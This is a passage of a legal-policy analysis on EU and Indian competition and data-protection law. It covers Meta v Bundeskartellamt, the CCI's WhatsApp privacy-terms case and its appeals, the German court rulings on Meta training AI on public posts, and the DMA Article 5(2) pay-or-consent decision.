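Commentators disagree about how far a data-protection authority's earlier decision binds a competition authority. Ribera Martínez (2023), in *Getting Clued Into The Interplay Between Data Protection Regulation and Competition Law*, thinks the competition authority has ample room to decide differently, or even to contradict the data-protection authority. Van de Waerdt (2023), in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, concludes that the competition authority may not find a breach of data-protection law where the data-protection authority has examined the conduct and found none. The text of the judgment supports Van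 de Waerdt. If a data-protection authority held that the ferry operator could lawfully copy its passengers' address books, a competition authority could not call the copying a breach, although it could still find the ticket terms abusive for another reason.

The Court did not say what happens if the data-protection authority objects to the investigation. Van de Waerdt infers that the competition authority must then drop any theory that rests on the GDPR, though it may pursue the firm on other grounds. This would give the lead data-protection authority a great deal of influence over AI cases, because if it accepts a developer's legal basis for training on personal data, competition authorities in all the other member states could no longer argue that the training is unlawful.

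### Contract and legitimate interests

The judges went through the legal bases on which Facebook might have relied without consent. AI developers rely on the same ones.

Data use is necessary to a contract only if it is "objectively indispensable for a purpose that is integral" to what the company has promised the user. The company has to show that it could not otherwise deliver the main subject of the contract, and that no workable, less intrusive alternative exists. Under paragraph 99, it is not enough that the contract mentions the data use or that the data are useful. Facebook rewrote its terms in July 2019 to state that users agree to see advertisements instead of paying, but under this test that wording alone could not make its data use necessary. Where a contract covers several services, each one needs its own justification.

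A chatbot can answer a question without its developer later training on the conversation. Under the Court's test, a developer would therefore struggle to justify the training as part of its contract with the user, and would need to rely on consent or legitimate interests.

A company that relies on legitimate interests must tell people what the interest is when it collects their data. The data is not necessary if the company could reasonably achieve its aim just as effectively by less intrusive means. A court weighing the company's interest against the person's considers what people can reasonably expect, how much data is involved and how strongly the processing affects them, and it takes particular care when children are involved.

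| Purpose | Ground | The Court's answer | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised content | Contract | Useful, but apparently unnecessary, since Facebook could offer an equivalent service without it | 102 |
| Seamless use of Meta's services | Contract | Apparently unnecessary, since people can use each service separately | 103–104 |
| Personalised advertising | Legitimate interests | Users' interests prevail | 115–118 |
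| Network security | Legitimate interests | A legitimate aim, but the national court must check whether it requires data from outside Facebook | 119–121 |
| Product improvement | Legitimate interests | Possibly a legitimate aim, but doubtful that it outweighs users' interests | 122–123 |
| Sharing data with the police | Legitimate interests | Not a legitimate interest of a private company, though a legal obligation may require it | 124 |

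The Court was firmest on advertising. Advertising can be a legitimate interest, and it pays for a service that users receive for free. But the Court held that users cannot reasonably expect the network to use their data for personalised advertising without their consent, and it did not leave this for the Düsseldorf court to verify. Its wording was also broader than the case required, since it covers users' personal data in general, while the Bundeskartellamt had objected only to data from outside the network.

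The Court's answer on product improvement is more relevant to AI developers. It accepted that making a service more efficient and attractive can justify using personal data, and a better model is arguably a better product. But the Court doubted the argument in Facebook's case because Facebook collected so much data, the effect on users was significant, and they could not reasonably have expected it. Regulators and courts have since had to decide whether people could reasonably have expected a company to train a model on posts they wrote years ago.

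The GDPR also bars companies from using sensitive data, such as data about health, politics, religion or sexual orientation, except in narrow cases such as explicit consent. Visiting a dating site or a party's website can reveal sensitive information, and the Court held that visitors do not make that information public by doing so. It added in paragraph 89 that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the stricter rules apply to the whole set even if only one item is sensitive. Van de Waerdt considers this the judgment's biggest contribution apart from its ruling on competition authorities. The case concerned a social network that linked data to named accounts, and the Court did not consider what the rule would mean for text gathered in bulk from the web, where sensitive remarks about identifiable people are common.

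Otherwise, Van de Waerdt sees little new in this part of the ruling. In 2014, a group of EU privacy regulators had already rejected the idea that behavioural profiling is necessary to a contract. He finds it worrying that the Court still had to spell the rules out.

### Consent to a dominant firm

The Bundeskartellamt had rejected Facebook users' consent largely because of the network's dominance. The Court held that people can validly consent to a dominant firm's use of their data (paragraph 147). It nevertheless called dominance "an important factor" in whether consent is valid, because users may be unable to refuse without suffering for it, and because the imbalance of power makes it easier for the firm to impose conditions that the service does not need. The firm has to prove that consent was free.

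Under paragraph 150, consent is free only if users can refuse particular uses of data that the service does not need without having to give up the service. The firm must offer an equivalent alternative without those uses, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". In Facebook's case the judges also expected separate consent for data from inside and outside the network. Without separate consent, a court must presume that consent to the use of the outside data was not free. Since January 2020 Facebook had let people disconnect data about their activity elsewhere, but they had to find and change a setting, which is not the same as being asked first.

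Van de Waerdt finds the reasoning on dominance ambiguous. Any company that relies on consent must already let people refuse separate uses and must not make the service conditional on data it does not need, so it is unclear what more a dominant firm must do. He contrasts this with employment, where regulators generally do not accept an employee's consent because the employer has too much power. Dominance probably matters most as evidence of whether users consented freely. A small forum can argue that anyone who dislikes its terms can join another, but a network that everyone's friends use would find that hard to argue.

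The judges did not say how to calculate an appropriate fee, or when a fee is so high that it pressures users to consent. If the ferry operator offered to leave passengers' address books alone for €2 a trip, most people would call that a real choice, but at €50 almost everyone would hand over the address book. To draw that line, an authority needs some idea of what the service costs and what the data are worth. The Bundeskartellamt avoided this pricing problem by treating data clauses as contract terms. The question might be easier for a chatbot subscription, because it is hard to argue that the developer needs a further fee to stop training on the chats of someone who already pays.

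### What the Court left open

The Court did not explain when a GDPR breach amounts to an abuse, and Brook and Eben observe that it left open how much weight a breach should carry. It also did not explain when a competition authority needs to examine GDPR compliance. According to Diritti Comparati, an Italian comparative-law site, the Court never distinguished cases in which the examination is essential from those in which it is only useful. Ribera Martínez sees the necessity requirement as a real limit on competition authorities, but one that the Court left undefined.

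The Court also did not mention the test for unfair terms from *BRT v SABAM* and later cases, under which an authority asks whether the firm imposed the terms and whether it needed them. In paragraph 47 it relied instead on *Deutsche Telekom v Commission* (2021), a case about a telecoms company's treatment of its rivals. Under that paragraph, the question is whether the dominant firm hindered competition by methods other than those of normal competition, which fits exclusionary abuse better than exploitation. Van de Waerdt argues that the ruling covers exploitation too, since the judges referred to abuse without distinguishing its types and told authorities to consider the consequences for consumers. That is a reasonable inference, but anyone bringing a pure exploitation case under Article 102 will find the Commission's decision against Apple more useful.

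The Court did not have to rule on causation, partly because the Düsseldorf judges had softened their position. In 2019 they had insisted that, for causation, Facebook must have been unable to impose such terms under competition. Brook and Eben note that in their 2021 reference the judges accepted a link with market power, because a company facing effective competition would be unwise to insist on terms that the GDPR forbids. They thus treated an unlawful term as evidence of market power, which is open to the old objection that companies without market power also break the GDPR.

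Brook and Eben mainly criticize the Court for ignoring the relationship between German and EU competition law. A national authority that applies its own law on dominance must also apply Article 102 if the conduct affects trade between member states, although national rules on dominant firms may be stricter. The Bundeskartellamt had applied only German law. The Düsseldorf court called this a procedural error but considered it irrelevant to the questions it referred to the Court of Justice, which treated the two laws as equivalent. Brook and Eben conclude that nobody can tell from the judgment whether an authority could bring an identical case under Article 102.

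Van de Waerdt is more optimistic and thinks that even the European Commission could do so. No EU-level body enforces the GDPR, so the Commission has no direct counterpart to consult, but he suggests it could ask the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data-protection authorities and in which the Commission has a non-voting seat. The Commission also already judges whether other countries' privacy laws offer protection equivalent to the GDPR's. But the Court's answer refers to "a competition authority of a Member State", so the Commission would have to persuade the EU courts that the reasoning extends to it.

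### Should competition law enforce data protection?

Supporters of the ruling point to weak enforcement of the GDPR. National data-protection authorities often say they lack money, and Van de Waerdt welcomes letting a better-equipped authority pursue the same conduct and impose larger fines. Kerber and Zolna, in a 2022 article on the Facebook case, argue that digital markets suffer from both weak competition and poorly informed consumers, and that where competition law and the GDPR both apply, the choice between them should depend partly on which works better. Van de Waerdt also thinks a firm could be penalised under both without being punished twice for the same offence, because the two laws protect different interests.

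The judgment supports this argument less than its supporters suggest. The Court allowed competition authorities to consider the GDPR because they are not enforcing it. An authority that took a case mainly because the privacy regulator was short of staff would come close to enforcing the GDPR itself. Van de Waerdt accepts that an authority must still prove an abuse, so competition law can fill the gap only where the firm is dominant.

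Colangelo (2023) makes the fullest case against the approach in *The Privacy-Antitrust Curse*. The paper was written for the International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre that receives funding from companies on both sides of the debate. He argues that breaking almost any law can save a dominant firm money or raise its rivals' costs. If that were enough to establish abuse, competition authorities would become regulators of the whole economy.

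Van de Waerdt replies that most GDPR breaches would not qualify as abuse. Facebook had no legal basis for collecting the data, which gave it far more than a law-abiding competitor could gather, and users could not easily leave. A dominant firm that words a privacy notice badly or neglects a security measure would rarely gain a comparable advantage. This distinction is workable, but he also accepts that a breach of environmental law could be an abuse in a market where customers care about being green. Colangelo could fairly call this the expansion he warned about, limited only by the need to prove an effect on competition.

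Colangelo also argues that the two laws often conflict. A competition authority may want an incumbent to share its data so that others can compete, while the people it describes may not want anyone else to have it. Firms can exploit this conflict by citing privacy as a reason to exclude rivals. His main example is Apple, which requires apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps. Several authorities have investigated whether the policy served Apple's own commercial interests. The duty to consult partly addresses the problem, because a competition authority can ask the privacy regulator whether the GDPR requires what the firm says it does. Consultation cannot settle whether a firm that goes beyond the legal minimum does so for its users or for itself.

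He also notes that people differ greatly in how much they value privacy, which makes it hard to say when a service has become worse. An authority that relies on the GDPR has less need to measure those preferences, since legislators have already set a minimum level of protection. The harder problem is whether competition would produce better data terms. Colangelo cites Cooper and Yun (2022), who found no systematic relationship between market concentration and privacy ratings. That finding weakens any theory that relies on what competitive firms would have offered, including the Federal Court of Justice's theory of the missing choice. It matters less if an authority relies on whether the firm imposed terms it did not need, as the Commission did against Apple.

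Ribera Martínez takes a position between the two camps. In her reading, the Court made access to personal data something companies compete over, but it did not make privacy a goal of competition law or assume that a service that collects less data is better.

The EDPB's *Position paper on Interplay between data protection and competition law* (2025) called for closer cooperation between competition and data protection authorities. On 28 April 2026, the board and the Commission agreed to write joint guidance on selected situations in which one body of law is relevant to the other, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and European Data Protection Board agreed to develop joint guidance* (2026). In July 2026, with the text still in preparation, they announced an event for 15 October at which companies and others could comment, according to the EDPB's *Stakeholder event on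 guidelines on the interplay between data protection and competition* (2026). The same month, the board asked for a clear legal basis for regulators to share information with one another. Germany already has one in section 50f of its competition act, which lets competition and data protection authorities exchange even trade secrets where their work requires it.

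## WhatsApp's 2021 privacy terms in India and Turkey

The Competition Commission of India (CCI) opened a case much like Germany's over the data terms of WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service. India had no general data-protection law in force at the time, so the CCI had to explain why the terms were unfair without pointing to a breach of anything like the GDPR. Turkey's competition authority examined the same terms and also found an abuse, but for a different reason.

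### What WhatsApp asked users to accept

From 5 January 2021, WhatsApp showed its Indian users a notice about new terms and a new privacy policy. Users had to agree by 8 February to keep using the service, according to the Competition Commission of India's decision in the case, *Updated Terms of Service and Privacy Policy for WhatsApp users* (2024). WhatsApp directed anyone who preferred to delete their account to its help pages.

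Under the policy, WhatsApp could share information with Meta's other companies, which could use it to suggest friends, personalise content and show advertisements. The information included users' phone numbers, IP addresses, device details, payment data and dealings with businesses on WhatsApp. WhatsApp could not share messages between friends and family, because it encrypts them and cannot read them. WhatsApp said it also did not share contact lists or records of who had messaged whom.

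In 2016, when WhatsApp first announced that it would share data with Facebook, it gave existing users 30 days to opt out of sharing their account information for Facebook's advertising and products. People who joined later never had that option. The 2021 update offered no opt-out, although WhatsApp said it would still respect the choices users had made in 2016. A separate policy for users in Europe gave them rights to see, correct, move and erase their data and to object to some uses of it.

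WhatsApp postponed the deadline to 15 May, and on 7 May it announced that nobody would lose their account or any functions for refusing the new terms. It told the Indian government that it would keep this promise at least until a data-protection law took effect. In February 2023, when most users had already accepted the terms, the Supreme Court of India ordered the company to publicise the promise in full-page advertisements in five national newspapers. The court was hearing a separate privacy challenge to WhatsApp's policies.

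### Why the CCI called the terms unfair

Section 4(2)(a)(i) of India's Competition Act 2002 forbids a dominant firm from imposing an unfair condition in the purchase or sale of a service, which is close to the wording of Article 102(a). The CCI defined the market as messaging apps on smartphones in India, excluding email, text messages and Apple's iMessage. WhatsApp argued for a much wider market for "user attention", in which it would compete with games and films. It pointed out that people used Netflix, X and Snapchat more during its outage in October 2021. The CCI replied that, by the same reasoning, groceries and travel would belong in a single market because people pay for both out of the same income. That seems right, since watching a film doesn't let people contact their family while WhatsApp is down.

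WhatsApp had 534 million monthly users in India and Telegram about 86 million, according to the appeal judgment, *Meta Platforms Inc vs Competition Commission Of India & Ors* (2025). The CCI doubted an estimate by the competition scholar Pinar Akman that 86% of users also used a rival app, because the rivals would then have had far more users. It added that having a second app makes little difference, because users of one app cannot message users of another.

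The CCI then asked whether WhatsApp had imposed the terms and whether they were unfair. It found that WhatsApp had imposed them, because users who refused stood to lose a service they depended on. It was harder to explain why the terms were unfair without a data-protection law. The CCI treated privacy as part of the quality of a free service, so taking more data for the same messaging was like selling a worse product at the same price. It thought users could legitimately expect to decide how WhatsApp collected and used their data. The sharing also served purposes unrelated to delivering messages, such as advertising on Facebook. And WhatsApp had described the data in open-ended words like "includes" and "such as", so users could not know what they were giving up.

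The CCI compared the terms with WhatsApp's own conduct at other times and in other places, rather than with a legal standard. When WhatsApp explained that its European terms differed because of the GDPR, the CCI answered that they still showed that more transparency and choice were feasible. This comparison is much easier than working out what a competitive market would have produced, as the Düsseldorf court had asked the Bundeskartellamt to do. But the European terms are weak evidence of what competition would produce, because a law required WhatsApp to offer them.

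The comparison with 2016 is also incomplete. Anyone who joined WhatsApp after August 2016 had no opt-out to lose, and in 2017 the CCI itself had dismissed a complaint about the 2016 policy. The appeal tribunal answered that the CCI had done so without a full investigation and that the 2021 policy was much broader. WhatsApp disputed that the policy was broader. The new policy listed items that the old one did not, such as battery level and the time and frequency of a person's activity, but WhatsApp said the old list had only given examples. The CCI objected that this reading would let a dominant firm collect ever more data under vague old wording. That is a good criticism of the wording, but it does not show how much more data WhatsApp took after 2021.

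The two sides also disagreed about whether the notices had coerced anyone. The CCI calculated that 264.5 million people had accepted by 7 May 2021, or 61% of daily users. WhatsApp counted only people who already had accounts in January, and found that 43% of them had accepted by 7 May, while another 41% accepted later, when refusing no longer carried a penalty. By March 2023 some 15% had still not accepted. The later acceptances suggest that many people would have clicked "accept" without any threat, but they are imperfect evidence of willingness, because the CCI found that WhatsApp did not tell users on the later screens that refusing was now harmless, and gave them only an "accept" button.

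The CCI did not conduct a survey, though one might have helped, as it did in Germany. Meta and WhatsApp objected that the Supreme Court had insisted on hard evidence in *Schott Glass*, a 2025 competition case. The tribunal held that the CCI could infer coercion from the notices and from users' dependence on the app, and it considered the exact numbers unimportant.

Lastly, WhatsApp argued that other companies offered no opt-out either. The CCI rejected this defence, reasoning that a dominant firm has a higher responsibility, much as the European Commission had done in Apple's case.

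### Meta's argument that privacy law should decide

Meta and WhatsApp argued throughout that the CCI was treating privacy questions as competition questions. They said data-protection law should govern whether users had validly consented and whether WhatsApp collected too much data. The Supreme Court and the Delhi High Court were already hearing challenges to the policies, and the CCI had assured the High Court that it would look only at competition. India also had rules from 2011 on sensitive personal data, and in 2023 parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act. WhatsApp relied on *Bharti Airtel*, in which the Supreme Court had made the CCI wait until the telecoms regulator decided whether mobile networks were giving a competitor, Jio, enough connections.

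The obvious weakness in the comparison with telecoms was that the CCI had no equivalent regulator to wait for. The 2023 Act was not yet in force because the government had not finished the rules under it. The Delhi High Court had also rejected the argument in August 2022, when Meta and WhatsApp tried to stop the investigation. It reasoned that if the Supreme Court upheld the privacy policy, the CCI could still ask whether the policy was an abuse, and if the Supreme Court struck it down, the CCI could examine the period in which it had applied. Inc42's *WhatsApp Privacy Policy Places Users In "Take It Or Leave It" Situation* (2022) reported the High Court's remark that WhatsApp offered users a "mirage" of choice. The Supreme Court declined to intervene that October.

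The CCI said that privacy law and competition law do not conflict, and the tribunal agreed. In the tribunal's view, competition law covers whether a firm used its market power to get consent, which is a separate question from whether that consent was valid under privacy law.

The CCI cited *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* to show that a competition authority may consider data practices, and WhatsApp replied that the Court of Justice had also required authorities in that ruling to consult privacy regulators. In summarising the ruling, the tribunal mentioned only that excessive data sharing can be an abuse. It could leave out the duty to consult because there was no privacy regulator. The tribunal said that the CCI would keep its powers once the new Act applied, but not what should happen if a privacy regulator had approved the terms.

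That question has become more pressing since the government issued the rules. In October 2026 the Supreme Court asked the government to respond to a petition alleging that parts of the new Act and the rules infringe press freedom and the right to information, according to Business Standard's *SC notice to govt on news publishers' plea challenging data protection law* (2026).

India's lack of a data protection law helped the CCI keep its jurisdiction but made unfairness harder to prove. It also affected users, because WhatsApp's promise not to penalise those who refused the new terms lasted only until such a law took effect.

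### Harm to users and harm to rivals

Besides exploitation, the CCI found two exclusionary abuses in a second market, online display advertising in India. It found that Meta had denied rivals access to that market and had used its dominance in messaging to protect its position in advertising. Suppose the ferry operator that copies its passengers' address books also owns a hotel on the island and uses the addresses to advertise rooms. Besides reducing the passengers' privacy, this takes guests from the other hotels, which have no such list.

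Turkey's competition authority had relied on the second kind of harm, the exclusion of competitors. It opened an investigation into the 2021 update on its own initiative and decided the case on 20 October 2022. The Indian judgment quotes an OECD report on the decision, which describes Meta as "complicating the activities of its competitors" in social networking and display advertising. According to the report, Meta had also created barriers to entry by combining data from Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Users' consent makes no difference to this kind of harm, as with the exclusion theory in the German case. The Indian tribunal counted the decision among the foreign rulings that treat excessive data practices as abuse, but the passage it quoted supports the CCI's findings about advertising much better than its finding about users.

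The two charges require different proof. For exploitation, the CCI could rely mainly on WhatsApp's notices and policies and on users' dependence on the app. For exclusion, it had to show that the data mattered in a different market, so it asked advertising firms what effect they expected from the update. Most thought it would strengthen Facebook, and one, Xapads, warned that smaller firms might have to leave the market. Another, Affle, thought Indian advertising was growing fast enough for Facebook to gain without others losing. WhatsApp objected that the CCI's figures on Meta's advertising revenue ended in mid-2021, too early to show any effect of the update. The tribunal accepted that the effects might come later, and noted the CCI's argument that combined data cannot easily be separated.

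The remedies differ as well. On 18 November 2024, the CCI fined Meta 213.14 crore rupees (2.13 billion rupees), about $25.3 million according to Wolters Kluwer's *Analysing CCI’s Order on WhatsApp’s 2021 Privacy Policy*. It then treated two kinds of sharing separately:

- For advertising, it banned WhatsApp from sharing user data with other Meta companies for five years, whatever users wanted.
- For other purposes unrelated to providing WhatsApp, the company could not make sharing a condition of using the service. It had to offer an opt-out through a prominent notice in the app and a tab in the settings, including to people who had already accepted.

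WhatsApp also had to explain which data it shared for which non-advertising purposes. Like the consent requirement in Germany, the opt-out did little for rivals, while the ban would have protected them. But the ban would also have stopped WhatsApp from sharing the data of users who did not mind, which is hard to justify if the only harm is to users.

### The appeals

Meta and WhatsApp appealed to the National Company Law Appellate Tribunal, which suspended the ban in January 2025 but left the other directions in force. The tribunal feared that the ban could cause WhatsApp's business model to collapse, noted that the service was free, and thought that the coming data-protection law might cover the problem.

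On 4 November 2025 the National Company Law Appellate Tribunal ruled on the appeal itself. It upheld the fine and the findings that Meta had imposed unfair conditions and denied rivals market access, as The Week's *NCLAT sets aside CCI ban on WhatsApp sharing of user data* (2025) reported. It overturned the finding that Meta had used its dominance in messaging to protect its advertising business, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Company Law Appellate Tribunal partially upheld Meta and WhatsApp appeal*. It also struck down the five-year data-sharing ban as not sustainable, according to MLex's *WhatsApp dominance abuse confirmed, but Indian tribunal overturns 5-year data-sharing ban* (2025).

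The result is awkward because the tribunal kept a finding that the data sharing shut out rivals but struck down the ban, the only measure designed to prevent that. This also left a gap in user protection, since the CCI's remaining directions covered sharing for purposes other than advertising. Read literally, people could have refused every use except advertising, which the case was mostly about. On 15 December 2025 the tribunal clarified that users must be able to opt out of both kinds of sharing, as Republic World reported. Even so, Indian users have to opt out, whereas the Bundeskartellamt had ordered Facebook to ask for consent first.

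Meta, WhatsApp and the CCI all appealed to the Supreme Court. At a hearing on 3 February 2026, Chief Justice Surya Kant's bench called the policy a "decent way" of stealing private information and threatened to dismiss the companies' appeal unless they undertook not to share user data, according to Supreme Court Observer's *SC comes down heavily on WhatsApp and Meta*. The Week (2026) reported that the judges were also concerned about "silent customers" who depend on digital services without understanding what happens to their data. These were oral remarks, which the court has not adopted as findings.

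On 23 February the companies dropped their request for a stay and promised to carry out the tribunal's directions by 16 March, according to The Hitavada's *Will comply with CCI directions on data sharing, WhatsApp tells SC*. The court told them to file proof with the CCI that they had complied, and kept the main appeals pending. Press coverage since then mentions no ruling on those appeals. They include the CCI's challenge to the removal of the five-year ban, so the court may have to decide whether letting users refuse is an adequate remedy when the data also shuts out competitors.

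## Training AI on users' posts and chats

Indian users can now opt out of WhatsApp sharing their data. Meta gave Europeans a similar choice in 2025, when it began training its AI on their Facebook and Instagram posts. Consumer groups asked German courts to stop the training, and the judges had to decide whether a right to object sufficiently protects people who had posted for years without thinking of AI.

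### Meta's plan for European posts

Meta first tried to train AI on European users' posts in 2024. It told Ireland's Data Protection Commission about the plan in March, and on 10 June it announced that training would start on 26 June. The privacy group noyb complained to authorities in eleven EU countries, the Irish commission raised concerns, and Meta postponed the training. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board accepted that legitimate interests can in principle be a legal basis for training AI on personal data. Meta revised its plan and on 14 April 2025 announced a new start date of 27 May.

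Meta's plan covered everything adults had shared publicly since opening their accounts, including posts, comments, photos, videos and profile pictures. It also covered their exchanges with Meta AI, the company's assistant. Meta did not ask for consent. Users who disagreed could submit an objection form or make their posts private.

*AI hot mess* (Pesch, 2025) describes gaps in Meta's objection form. People can object to the use of their own posts but not of other people's posts about them, so a person who objects can still appear in the training data through a friend's holiday album. Nobody can object on behalf of an institution's account, such as a school's page. Private messages between friends and family stay out of the training data unless someone in the conversation shares them with Meta's AI, and then the other people have no say. Pesch nevertheless credits Meta with giving users more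 control than its rivals did. Users of X mostly learned from a viral post that xAI was training its model, Grok, on their tweets by default.

### Why the Cologne court let the training begin

On 12 May 2025 the consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, applied to the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an injunction. The court refused it on 23 May, and the association has published the judgment. In urgent proceedings like this one, judges only have to find a fact more likely than not and cannot refer questions to the EU Court of Justice. The association had limited its application to public posts, so the court did not rule on people's chats with Meta AI.

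The court applied the usual three-step test for legitimate interests and readily found the first step met. Meta wanted to offer an assistant that could answer questions, plan holidays and draft texts, and that was familiar with regional customs. A commercial aim of this kind can be legitimate.

The second step was to assess necessity. The association had suggested that Meta train on anonymised data, on synthetic (artificially generated) data, or only on people's exchanges with the assistant. The court saw no alternative that would reliably work as well. It thought gathering text from the open web would intrude further because Meta's safeguards would not apply there. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, had proposed asking people for permission. The Brussels Times' *Meta served with 'cease and desist' notice for using Europeans' data* reports his estimate that agreement from 10% of Meta's roughly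 400 million European users would be enough to learn the languages and idioms. The court stressed that Meta depended on large amounts of data, but the posts of 40 million people would also be a large amount.

Most of the argument concerned the third step, in which the court weighed Meta's interest against those of the people in the data. It reasoned that training on the posts would rarely cause new social or professional harm, because they were already public and search engines could find them. Meta had also removed some identifying details. But the judges accepted that a model can memorise and reproduce personal data, that few people understand how it works, and that data can be deleted from a trained model only to a limited extent. Meta promised not to use deleted material in later training, so that the information would gradually fade.

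The court then asked whether users could reasonably have expected the training. It found that they could for anything posted after 26 June 2024, because Meta had by then made its intention public. It found that they could not for older posts, because most people had long known nothing about AI training, and building a general-purpose model went far beyond the product improvements they might have had in mind. The court also held that industry practices, such as scraping the web for training data, do not determine what people should expect.

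The court nevertheless allowed Meta to use the older posts. It reasoned that users could object or make their posts private, and that Meta's interest deserved extra weight because the EU's AI Act aims to make Europe a leader in trustworthy AI. The reliance on objections is the weakest part of the balancing. The objection form has to make up for the fact that users could not have expected this use when they posted, but it helps only people who read the notice. The court acknowledged that ordinary users can hardly assess the technical questions involved, but replied that anyone in doubt was free to object.

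### Sensitive data and people without accounts

Sensitive data was a harder problem for the Cologne court because the Court of Justice had held in the Facebook case that a single sensitive item brings a whole dataset under the stricter rules if the company cannot separate it out. The Cologne judges accepted that Meta's training data would certainly contain such items.

In the judges' view, users who publicly describe their own illness have made that information public, so the ban on using sensitive data no longer applies to it. They cannot waive that protection for a friend whose illness they describe. The court drew on a 2019 judgment of the Court of Justice on search engines, under which an operator has to examine sensitive data only after the person concerned asks for its removal. The ban on using the friend's data would therefore take effect only once the friend had asked Meta to remove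 it. The judges thought that any other reading would make it impossible to train a large model in Europe, which the legislators who wrote the AI Act could not have intended. They left open whether to refer the question to the Court of Justice in full proceedings.

In a second case that August, the Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court (2025) pointed out a flaw in the comparison with search engines. People can search for their own name to find a page they want removed, but they cannot look inside a training dataset, so the friend would have to object to data they have no way to find.

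SOMI, a Dutch foundation that researches markets and brings consumer claims, brought that second case, applying for an injunction on 27 June 2025, a month after the training began. On 12 August the Schleswig judges rejected the application because SOMI had known of the plan since April and waited too long. But they said that Meta was very probably breaking the rules on sensitive data, at least for people without accounts whom users had mentioned or photographed. Meta had conceded that its model might in rare cases output personal data about private individuals, and the judges inferred that the model must contain such data. They also said that a company cannot use legitimate interests to justify processing sensitive data. These remarks did not decide the case and bind no other court, but they contradict the Cologne judgment on its most doubtful point.

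The Austrian Supreme Court has since ordered Meta to keep sensitive data apart from other data and rejected the company's argument that it cannot technically separate them, as Marchandon reported for Reuters. Schrems brought the case over Facebook's advertising, not AI training, where separation is probably harder, but Meta can no longer count on courts to accept technical difficulty as an excuse.

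### How regulators and critics received the ruling

The Cologne court relied heavily on the data-protection authorities, whose positions were not fully settled. Digital Policy Alert records that the Irish and Hamburg authorities considered the processing possible under certain conditions. The Irish authority said so in a one-page press release the night before the hearing. It had neither banned the training nor formally approved it, and had told Meta to report in October 2025 on how well the safeguards worked.

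Hamburg's commissioner, who supervises Meta's German office, told the court that legitimate interests could in principle cover the training. But he doubted the need for especially intrusive data, such as credit card numbers, and he distinguished between improving an existing service and building a stand-alone model for anyone to use. The commissioner also announced that he would start an urgent procedure to stop Meta in Germany, according to Pesch, who spoke to two people present. He dropped the plan on 27 May, citing the judgment and the need for a consistent European position.

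The law firm Freshfields (2025) found the ruling convincing, but Pesch calls its reasoning fundamentally flawed. She objects that the judges never identified the model as Llama, which Meta also released for others to build on, and so could not assess the risk that someone would extract personal data from it. They also relied on informal statements by a Meta manager in California and on a press release that cited no provision of the GDPR. Her account of the hearing comes from one person on the plaintiff's side and one independent observer, but her criticisms of the reasoning rest on the published text.

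No court has yet examined the training in full proceedings. MLex's *Meta faces German lawsuit over AI data use, manipulative chatbot design* (2026) reports that SOMI has brought a collective action in Germany, seeking damages for users under the GDPR, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act. A competition authority that wanted to call the training an abuse would still have no decision by the Irish commission to follow, and would have to consult the commission first under the duty set by the Court of Justice.

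### How Article 5(2) grew out of the Facebook case

The consumer association's other argument came from the Digital Markets Act (DMA). When the EU's legislators wrote the act, they turned the central demand of the Bundeskartellamt's Facebook order into a fixed rule for gatekeepers. The Commission designated Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, as gatekeepers in September 2023. Article 5(2) concerns their "core platform services", such as a social network or search engine, and forbids a gatekeeper to do any of the following without consent:

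1. process personal data from other companies' services that use its platform in order to sell online advertising;
2. combine personal data from a core platform service with data from its other services or from other companies;
3. use personal data from a core platform service in services that it provides separately, or the other way round;
4. sign users in to its other services in order to combine their data.

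The ban does not apply if the gatekeeper offers the user a specific choice and obtains consent that meets the GDPR's standard. People who refuse must get an equivalent but less personalised service, and the gatekeeper may not repeat the same request more than once a year. It cannot rely on contract or legitimate interests as a legal basis instead. An authority enforcing the ban does not have to prove dominance, harm or causation, which were disputed for years in the Facebook case. If the ban applied to Meta's training, Meta would have needed users' consent, and giving them a form to object would not have been enough.

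The Cologne court held that Meta was not "combining" data when it put posts from Facebook and Instagram into one training dataset. On the court's reading, a company combines data only if it matches a person's data from one service with the same person's data from another. Meta had put partly de-identified fragments into an unstructured dataset without linking them by user.

The judges reasoned that Article 5 is a closed list of specific prohibitions, so a practice does not breach it merely by touching on its purpose. They added that the rule came from the Facebook case, which concerned profiles of individual users, and that its legislators had not been thinking of AI training. Since each user consents for themselves, the provision also seemed to concern one person's data. The court acknowledged that some German scholars disagree, and that pooling data gives a gatekeeper the advantage the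 rule is meant to prevent.

The argument from consent is weak, because users could consent to having their own posts from both networks used in one dataset. Pesch adds that the law aims to stop gatekeepers from using accumulated data to keep out rivals, whatever the technology. That aim applies equally to pooled datasets and profiles. The court's best argument is that the rule's history concerns profiles, and a court reluctant to extend a prohibition backed by heavy fines could reasonably limit the rule to them.

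According to Pesch's two witnesses, Meta claimed that an unpublished Commission decision supported it but at first refused to produce the document. After the court insisted, Meta sent an excerpt of less than two pages, and the judges said at the hearing that the plan would clearly breach the ban. The next day they decided the opposite, citing a passage in the excerpt that refers to data about the same person. The Commission's decision concerned advertising and did not settle how broadly the word "combining" applies.

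The consumer association did not invoke the third prohibition, on using data in separate services, although it arguably fits better. A model trained on Instagram posts can be used in products unrelated to Instagram without anyone's posts being linked. SOMI raised the point in Schleswig, where Meta replied that its AI is a function of the platforms and not a separate service. The court did not decide the question because the application was late.

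### The pay-or-consent decision

The decision that Meta had partly disclosed was the Commission's first on Article 5(2). In November 2023 Meta had asked EU users of Facebook and Instagram either to consent to the use of their data for personalised advertising or to pay a monthly subscription for a service without advertisements. Meta could cite the Court of Justice's remark in the Facebook case that a company may charge "an appropriate fee" to people who refuse consent.

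On 23 April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million. According to SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (2025), Meta did not give users the specific choice the law requires, a less personalised but otherwise equivalent service. An ad-free subscription does not meet this requirement because it is a different product at a different price. The Commission also found that users could not freely consent to the combination of their data. The finding covers only the period from March 2024, when the gatekeepers' obligations began, to November 2024, when Meta introduced a free version that it said used less data for advertising. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA* notes that the Commission was still assessing that version when it imposed the fine.

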